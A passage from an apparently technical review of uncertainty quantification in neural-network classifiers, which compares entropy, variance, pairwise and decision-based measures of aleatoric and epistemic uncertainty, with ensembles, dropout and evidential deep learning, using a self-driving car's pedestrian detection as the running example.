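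Entropy would reflect that disagreement, but it is awkward for continuous quantities. It can be negative, as Alamri and colleagues note, and the entropy of a mixture of bell curves has no exact formula. Guilhoto and colleagues therefore calculate a lower bound on the mutual information and use it to choose training examples.

Some developers of classifiers also use the variance of the networks' probabilities as the epistemic figure. This variance is related to the mutual information but not interchangeable with it. *Not Just How Much, But Where* (Toure and Stephens, 2026) shows that when the networks roughly agree, the mutual information is close to the sum, over the classes, of each class's variance divided by twice its average probability. The same variance therefore adds more to the mutual information when the class is improbable. If half the networks give "pedestrian" a probability of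 0.01 and half give it 0.03, the variance is the same as if they were split between 0.49 and 0.51, but the mutual information is about 13 times as large. A reviewer has to know whether a reported figure is the variance or the mutual information.

### What a small ensemble cannot show

The networks in an ensemble represent all the networks that training could have produced. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) shows which values the entropy formula can return with only N networks and C classes, whatever the networks output.

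For an ensemble of N networks and C classes, the epistemic figure cannot exceed the logarithm of the smaller of C and N. The figure measures how much knowing which network made the prediction reduces uncertainty about the label, so it cannot exceed the uncertainty about either the label or the network. With two classes, the limit is 0.693 nats for any ensemble. With a thousand classes and five networks, it is log 5, or 1.61 nats, while the total can reach 6.91. Whenever the total for such an ensemble is above 3.22 nats, more than half of it must be counted as noise.

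Some pairs of aleatoric and epistemic figures cannot occur. If the aleatoric figure is zero, every network must return a probability of 0 or 1. Five networks can then split between two classes only as 5–0, 4–1 or 3–2, so the epistemic figure must be 0, 0.500 or 0.673 nats. Any other epistemic figure requires at least one network to return a probability between 0 and 1, which raises the aleatoric figure above zero.

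This effect extends some way above zero. For a given total, epistemic uncertainty is highest when aleatoric uncertainty is lowest. Christensen and colleagues conjecture that, over the affected range of totals, aleatoric uncertainty reaches its minimum only when at most one network is unsure, and then only between two classes. That network's entropy is at most log 2, and the formula divides it by N. If the conjecture is right, the forbidden pairs all lie below an aleatoric value of log(2)/N, which is 0.139 nats for five networks and 0.069 for ten.

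They prove the conjecture for two classes. If two networks are both unsure, shifting a little probability towards a class in one and away from it by the same amount in the other leaves the average, and so the total, unchanged. In the right direction, the shift lowers the sum of the two networks' entropies, because entropy changes faster the closer a prediction is to certainty. An arrangement with two unsure networks therefore never has the smallest aleatoric part. For three or more classes, their simulations agree with the conjecture, but nobody has proved it. The bound of log(2)/N along their curves is proved for any number of classes, but it is still an open question whether those curves are the true edge of the forbidden region.

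The two-class result is enough to cast doubt on the acceptance claim. Suppose four networks return 0 for "pedestrian" and the fifth returns 0.3. This looks like disagreement between the fifth network and the rest, but the formula gives an aleatoric part of 0.122 nats and an epistemic part of 0.105, so most of the uncertainty is classed as noise. No other five outputs with the same average would give a larger epistemic part.

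More generally, with five networks and two classes, the aleatoric part is always larger when the average probability of a pedestrian is below about 7% or above about 93%. With ten networks, the thresholds are about 2% and 98%. Suppose a developer collects the pictures where a five-network classifier missed a pedestrian, giving an average probability under 7%, and reports that the uncertainty was mainly aleatoric in every case. That result was guaranteed, so it is no evidence that the pictures were noisy.

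A small ensemble also tends to make the epistemic figure too low, even where no value is forbidden. Suppose half the networks that training could produce would return 0.99 for a picture and the other half 0.01. The epistemic figure for all of them together is 0.637 nats. Five networks drawn at random give 0.528 on average, and one time in sixteen all five come from the same half, which makes the figure zero. Two networks give 0.318 on average, and the figure is zero half the time.

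Christensen and colleagues reduce this error with the jackknife, a standard statistical correction. It recalculates the figure with each network left out in turn and uses the change to estimate what a much larger ensemble would give. The correction needs no further runs of the networks, but it is only approximate. It also has no effect when all five networks agree, since leaving one out then changes nothing.

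### Larger networks and larger ensembles

Christensen and colleagues tested how much this matters for trained networks, using EfficientNet image classifiers in four sizes from 4 to 41 million weights. They trained the networks from scratch on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. For each dataset, they left three of the ten classes out of training and used them as unfamiliar inputs. They tried both ensembles and dropout.

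The outputs stayed within the predicted limits, and many had both figures close to zero. As the networks grew, both figures fell, but the epistemic one fell faster, dropping to about 20% of the total in the largest networks. The limits partly explain this, because larger networks are more confident, and confident predictions fall in the region where the aleatoric part must be larger. Christensen and colleagues do not claim this is the only cause. Larger networks may also agree more with each other.

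Larger networks were more accurate, and their figures were better at detecting unfamiliar inputs even though the share fell. The detection score measures how well a figure ranks unfamiliar pictures above familiar ones, and a ranking can improve while all the values shrink. A monitor with an unchanged alarm threshold may still raise fewer alarms with a larger network.

The experiments also give a reason to doubt that the two figures match their names. The aleatoric figure was often better than the epistemic one at picking out classes that the networks never saw. If the epistemic figure responds to missing knowledge and the aleatoric one to noise, the epistemic figure should be better at this.

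Adding networks to the ensemble raised the epistemic share and improved detection with both figures, but had no clear effect on which figure detected unfamiliar classes better. Much of the rise in the epistemic figure came from a smaller estimation error, since the corrected figure stayed mostly flat as the ensemble grew. In ensembles with fewer networks than classes, however, the corrected figure kept rising because its upper limit, log N for N networks, was rising too. Epistemic figures are therefore hard to compare between ensembles of different sizes, and a developer who moves from ten networks to five to save computing time has to set the alarm threshold again.

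These limits apply to the entropy formula, and other measures of disagreement may not share them. *Variance-Gated Ensembles* (Gillis, Xu and Trappenberg, 2026) describes one that compares every network with every other and never uses the average. It takes 20 comparisons for five networks and 2,450 for fifty, so the computation grows quickly. According to the survey by Gillis and Trappenberg, the entropy formula remains the default despite its known failures with small ensembles.

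## Choosing a measure that fits the decision

A developer with an ensemble large enough to avoid sampling errors must still choose a formula for measuring epistemic uncertainty. The ensemble represents a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over predictive distributions. With two classes, this is a belief about one number, the probability of a pedestrian, much like a belief about how often a bent coin lands heads. Even if this belief is exactly right given what the developer knows, different formulas give different epistemic figures for it.

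### Requirements for an epistemic measure

Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022), in *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, list the properties they think such figures should have. For a coin with an unknown bias, they are:

- No figure is ever negative.
- The epistemic figure is zero when the belief settles on a single bias.
- The epistemic figure and the total are highest for a uniform belief, which gives every bias from 0 to 1 the same weight.
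- The epistemic figure and the total rise when the belief spreads out around the same average. In a weaker version, they may also stay level.
- The aleatoric figure and the total rise, or at least stay level, when the belief moves towards a bias of one half without changing shape.
- The epistemic figure stays the same when the belief moves without changing shape.

Mutual information, the usual measure of epistemic uncertainty, is not highest for the uniform belief, and it changes when a belief's location shifts. The table gives the values in nats.

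| Belief about the coin's bias | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform from 0 to 1 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.193 |
| Either "always heads" or "always tails", equally likely | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| Uniform from 0.45 to 0.85 | 0.647 | 0.617 | 0.030 |
| Uniform from 0.3 to 0.7 | 0.693 | 0.666 | 0.027 |

Statisticians often use a uniform belief about the coin's chance of heads to express complete ignorance. But the formula gives this belief little more than a quarter of the epistemic uncertainty it gives someone who knows that the coin has either two heads or two tails, but not which. It counts the other 72% of the ignorant person's uncertainty as aleatoric. This is a problem for the acceptance claim. If a large ensemble's outputs for the velomobile covered the whole range evenly, the formula would attribute most of the uncertainty to noise, even though the networks had learned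 nothing about velomobiles.

The figures are correct as measurements of information. Someone who knows the coin is either two-headed or two-tailed learns everything about its bias from a single toss, while someone who knows nothing about the bias learns little. Wimmer and colleagues accept this and conclude that mutual information measures conflict between hypotheses rather than ignorance.

The drop from 0.030 to 0.027 is small, but Wimmer and colleagues would sooner have expected a rise, since the belief from 0.3 to 0.7 puts more weight near one half. The effect is larger near certainty. A belief of the same width from 0.6 to 1 scores 0.047, almost three quarters more than the belief from 0.3 to 0.7.

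However, two of the requirements conflict. We can replace each bias in the uniform belief with a gamble between 0 and 1 that has the same average, so that 0.3 becomes 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 with probability 0.7. This spreads the belief without moving its average, and the result is the belief split between "always heads" and "always tails". Any measure that always rises with spreading must therefore be higher for the split belief than for the uniform one. A measure can meet both requirements only in the weaker version, and then it must be equal for the two beliefs.

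Mutual information meets the requirement about spreading, although Wimmer and colleagues say it doesn't. Spreading a belief around the same average leaves the total uncertainty unchanged and lowers the average entropy, so mutual information, which is the difference between them, must rise. *Label-wise Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (Sale, Hofman and colleagues, 2024), a later paper by several of the same researchers, lists this property among those that entropy-based measures satisfy.

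A uniform belief may not mean ignorance. Someone who draws a coin from a bag they know holds every bias in equal numbers has the same belief about its bias as someone who knows nothing about the coin. Wimmer and colleagues suspect that a single probability distribution cannot express this difference, and point to richer representations, such as sets of distributions.

### The objection to adding the parts

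Wimmer and colleagues also doubt that the two parts should add up to the total. They expect both total and epistemic uncertainty to be at their maximum at the start of training, when the learner has no data. If the two share a scale, subtracting one from the other leaves an aleatoric uncertainty of zero. But if the coin is fair, its true noise is 0.693 nats. The difference could therefore be at best a lower limit on the noise, and this limit would rise to the true value as the learner gathered data.

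The entropy formula gives an aleatoric figure above zero only because it scores ignorance so low. For the uniform belief, that figure is 0.5 nats, which is an average over all possible biases. The true noise could be anything from 0 to 0.693 nats, so 0.5 is neither a lower nor an upper limit on it.

They found the same problem in experiments with trained networks. They trained classifiers on between 1% and 100% of the images in MNIST and CIFAR-10, using ensembles of ten networks and another method that approximates the uncertainty about one network's weights. If the aleatoric figure were a lower limit on the noise, it should have risen with more data, but in three of the four cases it started high and fell. They also shrank the images, in one case to about three pixels by three. The aleatoric figure rose, as it should, but in most cases the epistemic figure stayed very low even as accuracy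 collapsed.

Sale and colleagues defend adding aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty to get the total by defining all three as expected losses. The total is the loss one expects from the best prediction given one's current belief. The aleatoric part is the loss one would still expect after learning the true probabilities, and the epistemic part is the difference. The two parts add up to the total by definition, but the aleatoric part is still an average over the probabilities that might be true, so it can change when the belief does.

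### Alternative measures

Sale and colleagues propose replacing entropy with variance. They treat each class as a yes-or-no question. The epistemic part is the variance of the networks' probabilities for "yes", and the aleatoric part is the average of p(1 − p), where p is one network's probability for "yes". Adding each part over the classes gives its value for the whole prediction.

This variance doesn't change when a belief moves without changing shape, so it meets a requirement mutual information violates in the last two rows of the table. But it still doesn't score the uniform belief highest, because the epistemic variance summed over both classes is 0.167 for the uniform belief and 0.5 for the split one. Hüllermeier and Waegeman pointed out this flaw in 2019. Grünefeld, Frellsen and Hardmeier (2026), in *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms*,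 adopt the variance measure on the grounds that it avoids the violations Wimmer and colleagues found, but it doesn't avoid this one.

The stronger argument for the method is that it gives separate figures for each class. Sale and colleagues show a scan of a cancer patient for which an ensemble was fairly sure about melanoma but had high uncertainty of both kinds about lung cancer and lymphoma. A hospital could ask an expert to label more scans of only those two diseases. For the car, disagreement over whether a shape is a van or a lorry may matter much less than disagreement over whether it is a pedestrian, but a single figure for the whole prediction combines the two.

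As a general measure, variance did about as well as mutual information. Sale and colleagues trained five networks on pictures of clothing and tested how well each measure picked out handwritten digits. The chance that a random digit got a higher value than a random picture of clothing was 0.882 for variance and 0.895 for mutual information. With networks trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers, the corresponding chances were 0.761 and 0.760.

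Another proposal compares the networks with each other instead of with their average, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence. This is the expected extra log loss from predicting with one distribution when the outcomes come from another. According to Alamri and colleagues, Malinin suggested in 2019 averaging this divergence over all pairs of networks, and Schweighofer and colleagues later analysed the idea in depth. One reason to prefer this pairwise measure is that mutual information underestimates epistemic uncertainty when the networks' predictions are spread out but distinct. Gillis and Trappenberg list this as the main limitation of mutual information. For the uniform belief about the coin, the pairwise measure gives 0.5 nats, while mutual information gives 0.193.

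But the pairwise measure has no upper limit. It is infinite if one network gives a class a probability of zero and another doesn't, as with the split belief. A tiny change in a near-zero probability can therefore outweigh every other disagreement. Gillis and Trappenberg also describe a pairwise version based on the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed 0.69 nats but is less sensitive.

*Uncertainty Quantification for Regression using Proper Scoring Rules* (2025) reports that Bülte and colleagues drew up a similar list of requirements for continuous quantities, such as distance, and checked entropy and variance against it. *On the QUEST for Uncertainty Quantification via Highest Density Regions* (2026) uses requirements of this kind and finds problems with both measures. Entropy can be negative, and its value depends on the unit. A bell curve with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres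 has an entropy of −0.88 nats in metres and 3.72 in centimetres. Variance fails the requirement that a flatter, more spread-out distribution should never score lower. The QUEST paper proposes measures based on the smallest region that contains a chosen share of the probability. These measures meet all the paper's requirements, though they meet one requirement only in its weaker version.

*Uncertainty Quantification with Proper Scoring Rules* (Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier, 2025) uses the definition by expected losses to derive a set of measures from each of three losses, rather than looking for one measure that suits every purpose. Log loss gives the entropy formula, and squared loss gives variances. Zero-one loss, which is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one, gives an epistemic part that depends on which class each network gives the highest probability. The table applies all three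 sets of measures to the five outputs for the velomobile (0.95, 0.9, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.05).

| Loss | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic | Epistemic share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.693 | 0.348 | 0.345 | 50% |
| Squared | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.29 | 58% |
| Zero-one | 0.50 | 0.16 | 0.34 | 68% |

Every row uses the same networks and the same picture, so changing only the loss can change whether the uncertainty is described as "mostly epistemic".

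They then compared the measures on three tasks, and none was best on all three. Mutual information did best at detecting unfamiliar inputs, despite failing two of the requirements on Wimmer's list. Epistemic uncertainty calculated from zero-one loss was consistently best for choosing which examples to label. For selective prediction, where the classifier declines to answer the most uncertain cases, the best measure was total uncertainty, calculated with the loss that the developer uses to score the answers. A car that only has to decide whether to trust a prediction may therefore not need to separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

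### Starting from the decision

*Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* gives a general reason why the best measure depends on the task. The paper starts by separating the quantities that researchers have called by the same two names. "Aleatoric uncertainty" has meant:

- the entropy that would remain in the model's prediction after unlimited training data
- the randomness of the process that produces the training data
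- the randomness of the data used for testing
- the average entropy of the current networks' predictions, as in the usual formula

"Epistemic uncertainty" has meant:

- how far the entropy of the prediction would fall with unlimited training data
- the entropy of the belief about the network's weights
- mutual information, as in the usual formula

These quantities can differ widely. The best straight line through a step pattern still leaves 0.50 nats of entropy after unlimited data, even when the labels contain no randomness. If the developer trains on daytime pictures and tests on nighttime ones, the training and test data have different amounts of noise. Many settings of the weights produce the same predictions, so uncertainty about the weights may remain high after the predictions have settled.

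Bickford Smith and colleagues replace both words with an idea from decision theory. They start with an action a, an unknown outcome z and a loss ℓ(a, z), which states how bad the action is if the outcome occurs. Uncertainty is then the loss one expects, under one's own beliefs, from the best available action:

uncertainty = minₐ E[ℓ(a, z)]

If the action is to guess a number and the loss is squared error, the best guess is the mean, and its expected loss is the variance. If the action is to state probabilities and the loss is log loss, the best choice is to state the probabilities one believes, and the expected loss is their entropy. Two people with the same beliefs who face different decisions may therefore be right to use different measures of uncertainty.

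The car, for example, might have to choose between braking and driving on. Suppose hitting a pedestrian has a loss of 19 and braking needlessly has a loss of 1. If the probability of a pedestrian is p, driving on has an expected loss of 19p and braking has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the car should brake when p is above 0.05. The uncertainty, which is the expected loss of the better action, is highest at that threshold, where it is 0.95. At a probability of one half, where entropy is highest, it is only 0.5, because the car should clearly brake.

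The same loss also changes which disagreements matter. For the velomobile, the networks' average is 0.5 and the car brakes. Learning which of the five networks was right would not help, since braking is at least as good as driving on under each one's prediction. The epistemic part is therefore zero for this decision, although the mutual information is 0.345 nats.

Suppose that four networks return 0 for another picture and the fifth returns 0.2. The average is 0.04, so the car drives on, with an expected cost of 0.76. If we knew which network was right, the car would drive on in four cases out of five and brake in the other, with an expected cost of 0.16. The epistemic part is the difference, 0.60, but the mutual information is only 0.068 nats. A monitor that used mutual information would rank the velomobile far above this picture, even though better knowledge could change what the car does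 only for this picture.

Bickford Smith and colleagues measure how much uncertainty new data would remove by subtracting the uncertainty after training on the data from the uncertainty before. The result can be negative, since more data sometimes increases a model's uncertainty. It also depends on which data arrive, so they average it over everything that a stated plan for collecting data might produce, and call this average the expected uncertainty reduction. The loss, the training method and the collection plan determine its value.

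With unlimited data, this divides uncertainty exactly into reducible and irreducible parts. The paper advises against relying on that division in practice, because nobody has unlimited data, and recommends estimating how much a batch of realistic size would reduce uncertainty. The developer still has to approximate, simulating the new data with the current model and usually replacing retraining with a calculation that needs less compute. Both approximations tend to get worse as the batch grows.

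### What mutual information estimates

Bickford Smith and colleagues show that, under strict assumptions, mutual information is an estimate of how far the entropy of a prediction would fall with unlimited data. The assumptions include exact Bayesian updating (revising beliefs by the rules of probability) and enough data to identify one setting of the parameters. The estimate can be poor even when these assumptions hold.

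In one of their examples, a model learns the bias of a coin that is in fact fair, so the entropy of its prediction must end up at 0.693 nats. The table compares the mutual information with the actual long-run fall in that entropy for a model that starts with a uniform belief about the bias.

| Tosses seen | Mutual information | Actual long-run fall in entropy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.193 | 0 |
| One head | 0.137 | −0.057 |
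| Five heads, five tails | 0.040 | 0 |
| 50 heads, 50 tails | 0.005 | 0 |

After a single head, the estimated effect of unlimited data is to lower the entropy by 0.137 nats, but the entropy will actually rise by 0.057 nats. The calculation averages over all the biases that are still possible under the model, most of which would make the coin more predictable than it is. The error shrinks as tosses accumulate, so it is largest for cases with little data, such as the velomobile. A developer who makes the improvement claim therefore shouldn't present the epistemic figure as a forecast of how much uncertainty more data will remove.

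In the active-learning experiments that Bickford Smith and colleagues examined, choosing training examples by mutual information led to better predictions than choosing them by total entropy, although total entropy was usually the better estimate of the long-run fall in uncertainty. They suggest that the choice of the next example should depend on how much it will reduce uncertainty about the model's parameters, and that mutual information estimates this short-run gain more accurately.

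In the coin example, if the belief about the bias starts out uniform, the next toss lowers the entropy of that belief by exactly 0.193 nats, whether it lands heads or tails. Mutual information therefore gives the exact reduction for the next toss, but the wrong value for the long run. The authors don't claim that the short-run estimate is always better, and they note that choosing examples for their effect on the predictions of interest, rather than on the parameters, can work better still.

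### How one risk produces the rival measures

Alamri and colleagues also start from a loss, and they use it to explain why the rival measures disagree. Their sum of grounding and the usual epistemic and aleatoric figures is the log-loss case of a more general decomposition. The general version replaces the epistemic figure with a disagreement term and the aleatoric figure with an entropy term. It works for any strictly proper loss, meaning one that a forecaster can minimize on average only by reporting honest probabilities.

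With squared loss and two classes, the disagreement and entropy terms are the variance measures of Sale and colleagues. For a continuous quantity such as distance, squared loss gives the formula that Kendall and Gal used, and log loss gives the entropy version from Depeweg and colleagues. Researchers proposed these measures for different reasons, but each follows from the same decomposition, given a type of prediction and a loss.

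The measures differ because each loss has its own curvature, which determines how much a small disagreement counts at each probability. For two classes, the disagreement term is roughly half the curvature times the variance. The curvature is 2 everywhere for squared loss, but for log loss it is 1/(p(1 − p)), which is 4 at a probability of one half and 101 at 0.99. Because the curvature of log loss increases away from one half, the belief from 0.45 to 0.85 scored higher than the one from 0.3 to 0.7, although both have the same variance.

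Alamri and colleagues prove that the disagreement term stays the same under every such shift only if the curvature is constant, as it is for squared loss. They therefore interpret Wimmer's requirement as a choice of loss, not a rule for all measures. With two classes, a loss with constant curvature limits the penalty for giving a high probability to something practically impossible. Log loss has no such limit, so a developer who wants an unlimited penalty cannot also have a disagreement term that stays the same under every shift.

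This is a good answer to the requirement about shifts, but not to the requirement that the uniform belief score highest. Every disagreement term in this family rises when a belief spreads out around the same average, so they all score the split belief above the uniform one. Choosing a different loss doesn't change this, so anyone who requires complete ignorance to score highest has to use a measure outside this family.

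The decomposition also doesn't cover every decision. The car's loss for braking or driving on is not strictly proper, because forecasts of 0.5 and 0.9 lead to the same action and so to the same loss. Bickford Smith and colleagues' definition covers this case.

### What an assessor should ask for

An assessor should first ask what decision the figure is for and what the loss is, including how much worse a missed pedestrian is than a needless stop. A monitor might use the figure to decide whether the car slows down, while a data team might use it to decide which pictures to label next. The decision and the loss determine the measure. If the developer reports mutual information anyway, the assessor should ask for evidence that it works for this decision. Some such evidence exists for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing the next training examples, but there is much less for predicting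 what a year of data collection will achieve.

The loss may be hard to state exactly, as Bickford Smith and colleagues concede, but the developer can give a range of values and show whether the conclusion holds across it. In the braking example, a loss of 99 for a missed pedestrian would lower the threshold from 0.05 to 0.01. The car would then brake for the deer, to which every network gave a probability of 0.02, even though the networks and their uncertainty figures had not changed.

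The assessor should also check how the developer tested the classifier, because the usual test scores rest on assumptions about how bad each kind of error is. *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification* (Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues, 2026) identifies these assumptions for yes-or-no decisions. Accuracy is appropriate only if both kinds of error are equally bad. The Brier score, which uses squared loss, gives equal weight to every decision threshold between 0 and 1. Log loss gives the most weight to extreme thresholds, where one kind of error does almost no harm. Expected calibration error, a common measure of whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies, doesn't correspond to any weighting of the thresholds.

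For example, if one classifier returns 0.04 for a picture of a pedestrian and another returns 0.3, accuracy counts both as wrong. But a car that brakes above a threshold of 0.05 would brake only with the second classifier. Schneider and colleagues propose averaging the actual loss from decisions over the thresholds plausible for the application. A developer can calculate this average from labelled test pictures.

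To test the improvement claim, the developer can collect a small batch of pictures as planned for the full collection, retrain the networks, and measure how much the loss falls on separate test pictures of the difficult case. This measures the reduction directly, without using the current model to simulate the new pictures, though it doesn't show what would happen with unlimited data.

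## Checking what the epistemic estimate responds to

The usual measures of epistemic uncertainty are computed from a second-order distribution. In a real network, the training procedure produces that distribution, so changing the procedure can change the epistemic estimate even when the developer has learned nothing new. A developer can check for this by changing one thing at a time. The estimate should fall when useful training data are added and stay about the same when only the random seeds or the size of the starting weights change.

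### What ensembles and dropout leave fixed

The networks in an ordinary ensemble are all trained on the same data, so their disagreement cannot show how the predictions would have changed if the developer had collected different pictures from the same streets. Dropout has the same limitation because it uses only one trained network.

Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024), in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?*, propose judging epistemic estimates against a reference distribution. To build it, they draw many training sets from the same source, train a network on each, and record how much the predictions vary. Because this requires so many training sets, it is mainly practical in simulations.

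Jiménez and colleagues applied the yardstick to an artificial curve with known noise. They drew 20 training sets and trained 10 networks on each. The table compares the variance of the networks' predictions with the epistemic variance that three methods estimated from a single training set. The evidential network outputs a second-order distribution directly.

| Method | 100 training examples | 500 training examples |
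|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0.041 | 0.013 |
| Ensemble | 0.007 | 0.004 |
| Dropout | 0.009 | 0.008 |
| Evidential network | 0.003 | 0.013 |

With 100 examples, the ensemble's estimate was about a sixth of the reference variance. Dropout's estimate barely changed with five times as much data. The evidential network's estimate rose while the reference fell, so their agreement at 500 examples is probably a coincidence.

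The obvious fix, training each network on a different random sample of the training set (the bootstrap), didn't help here. The variance was only 0.006 at 100 examples. Resampling can only reuse examples the developer already has.

A developer with plenty of data can check for this failure by splitting the training set into separate parts and training several networks on each. Jiménez and colleagues did this with a real dataset, using 100 parts of 12,067 examples and five networks per part. If predictions for the velomobile vary much more between parts than between seeds on the same part, an ordinary ensemble is missing most of the variation. The size of the gap is only a rough guide, though, because each network is trained on far less data than one trained on the full set.

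### Networks that output a second-order distribution

Running five networks takes about five times as much computation as running one. Evidential deep learning avoids the extra computation by training a single network to return a second-order distribution in one pass.

With two classes, such as pedestrian and post, an evidential network returns two positive numbers that work like counts. Outputs of 1 and 1 represent a uniform belief about the probability of a pedestrian. Outputs of 51 and 51 represent that belief updated after seeing 50 pedestrians and 50 posts in similar pictures. Both beliefs have an average probability of 0.5, but the second is much narrower. With more classes, the network returns one number for each, and these numbers define a Dirichlet distribution.

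Training pictures come with labels, but nobody can supply the correct second-order distribution for a picture, so the loss has to score a whole distribution against a single label.

One approach averages the probabilities and then calculates the loss of that average. But outputs of 1 and 1 give the same average probabilities as outputs of 51 and 51, so their loss is the same on every label and training doesn't favor either pair. When Jürgens and colleagues trained such a network 40 times on the same data, changing only the starting weights, its outputs varied widely between runs.

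The more common approach for classifiers calculates the loss of each probability in the distribution and then averages the losses. *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation* (Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2022) proves that this pushes the network towards false certainty. For a fair coin, a uniform belief about the probability of heads has an average log loss of 1 nat per toss, while complete certainty that the probability is 0.5 has a loss of 0.693. The usual losses are convex, so spreading a belief around its average never lowers the loss. The belief with the lowest loss is therefore complete certainty that the coin lands heads 70% of the time, whether the data are seven heads in ten tosses or seven million in ten million.

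Developers prevent this collapse with a regulariser, here a penalty for moving away from the uniform belief. They choose its weight by hand. Jürgens and colleagues show that this choice amounts to fixing an "uncertainty budget", a total amount of epistemic uncertainty shared across the training examples.

In *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024) derive the exact outputs that minimise several common versions of the regularised loss. If the true probability of a pedestrian is p and the regulariser's weight is λ, these outputs are 1 + p/λ and 1 + (1 − p)/λ. Neither depends on the number of training examples. The table applies these expressions to p = 0.5, where the true noise is 0.693 nats.

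| Weight of regulariser | Equivalent number of coin tosses | Aleatoric figure | Epistemic figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | 0.583 | 0.110 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 0.653 | 0.040 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 0.688 | 0.005 |

With a weight of 0.1, the network's epistemic uncertainty ends up at the level expected after ten tosses, even if it trained on ten million examples. The aleatoric estimate also depends on the weight, although the noise in the data does not.

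Experiments support this. Shen and colleagues trained evidential networks on increasing amounts of real data, and accuracy rose while the epistemic estimate barely changed. Jürgens and colleagues compared evidential networks with the reference distribution from 100 resampled training sets, on an artificial problem with one input and two classes. The networks' distributions differed clearly from the reference, especially where there were no training data, and trying several regulariser weights did not remove the difference.

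An evidential network may still rank pictures usefully, because it can assign more of a shared uncertainty budget to unfamiliar pictures than to familiar ones. Jürgens and colleagues think this probably explains why such networks do well at detecting unfamiliar inputs. In Shen and colleagues' tests on CIFAR-10, detection always improved as the weight fell from 0.1 to 0.0001. Tuning the weight for detection therefore also makes the epistemic estimate for familiar pictures very small, whatever the network has learned about them.

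Bengs and colleagues went further in a follow-up, *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* (2023), concluding that there seems to be no loss on observed labels that leads to an accurate second-order distribution, and that learning one requires a prior belief. Shen and colleagues reply that this result is limited because developers can train on distributions instead of labels. They train several networks on different random subsets of the data, then train a single network to reproduce the spread of their predictions. The epistemic estimate then falls as the amount of data grows, and the method was among the best in their tests. The final network still needs only one fast pass once deployed, but the developer has to train all the other networks first.

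Shen and colleagues also found that the proofs of two of the three theorems in the 2022 paper are faulty, because they treat the entropy of a completely certain belief as zero when it should be minus infinity. The theorem about the loss without a regulariser is unaffected, and the new calculation replaces one of the faulty results with a stronger one.

Defenders have since tried to give the method a better foundation. Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Generalized Evidential Deep Learning*, interpret it as generalised Bayesian updating, in which the regulariser's weight determines how much each observation counts. But they accept that the epistemic estimate does not fall to zero with unlimited data. They treat the network's weights as fixed and reclassify the estimate as "distributional" uncertainty, which reinterprets it without changing how it behaves. *Variational Inference for Evidential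 Deep Learning* (2026) derives a training objective from a standard way of approximating Bayesian updating and presents it as theoretically sound. Shen and colleagues' theorem already covers an earlier loss with a similar derivation, so the derivation alone doesn't answer the criticism.

Other users accept the criticism but keep the method. *An Epistemic Position-Based Click Model* (2026), which models how people click on search results, treats evidential learning as a heuristic and relies on a regulariser and early stopping to prevent collapse. The software library *probly* (2026) sets the regulariser's weight to 1 for CIFAR-10 and to 0.01 for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs. A reviewer shouldn't compare epistemic estimates from networks trained with such different settings.

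The developer can easily detect this problem by training the network on a quarter, half and all of the data with the regulariser's weight fixed, then repeating one of these runs with a different weight. If the epistemic estimate changes with the weight but not with the amount of data, it cannot support the improvement claim.

### Agreement produced by training

Ensembles have no such regulariser, but Young proves that their disagreement can also reflect the training procedure rather than what is unknown. In one of the two cases he analyses, all the networks learn the same best prediction, so their disagreement disappears even though the epistemic uncertainty remains.

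In the closed delivery pod example, the developer could train each network on thousands of simulated towns, half of which have riders in their pods. Each network is then given ordinary streets from a new town and has to predict whether a pod there carries a rider. The ordinary streets contain no evidence about the pods, so a prediction of 0.5 minimizes expected log loss. Any network that trains well will approach that prediction, whatever its random seed.

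The proof relies mainly on the fact that if every network approaches the same prediction, any continuous measure of their disagreement approaches zero. A larger ensemble doesn't help. But the pods in the new town either have riders or don't, and a single observation would show which. To represent this uncertainty, half the networks would have to assign a high probability to a rider and half a low one. Good training removes this disagreement, because each network has a lower expected loss if it predicts an intermediate probability.

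Young tested the result on the noisy version of his two-region problem, where the true epistemic uncertainty is 0.368 nats throughout. He trained ensembles of eight small networks and repeated the experiment ten times. Their average epistemic estimate fell from 0.231 nats early in training to 0.00035 at the end. The early value wasn't a good estimate either, because it came from differences between the networks' starting weights.

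This result applies to networks that train on many related problems and learn to make the best prediction for a new one, so it doesn't directly cover an ordinary ensemble trained once on one collection of pictures. To check for this kind of collapse, a developer can record the epistemic estimate during training. If it keeps falling on pod pictures without any new information about pods, longer training is producing the agreement.

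### Disagreement left over from the starting weights

Young's other case is closer to an ordinary ensemble. The networks have more weights than training examples and fit the examples exactly, so the data leave some combinations of weights undetermined. Training never changes these combinations, so they keep their random starting values.

A model with two weights shows how an ensemble's variance can depend on the starting weights. The model predicts w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, and its only training example has x₁ = 1, x₂ = 0 and a correct output of 3. Gradient descent, the usual training algorithm, moves w₁ to 3 but leaves w₂ unchanged, because w₂ has no effect on the error. At a new input with x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, the prediction is therefore the starting value of w₂. If the developer draws starting weights with a standard deviation of 0.1, the ensemble's variance at that input is 0.01. With a standard deviation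 of 1, the variance is 1, which is a hundred times as large, although both ensembles learned from the same example.

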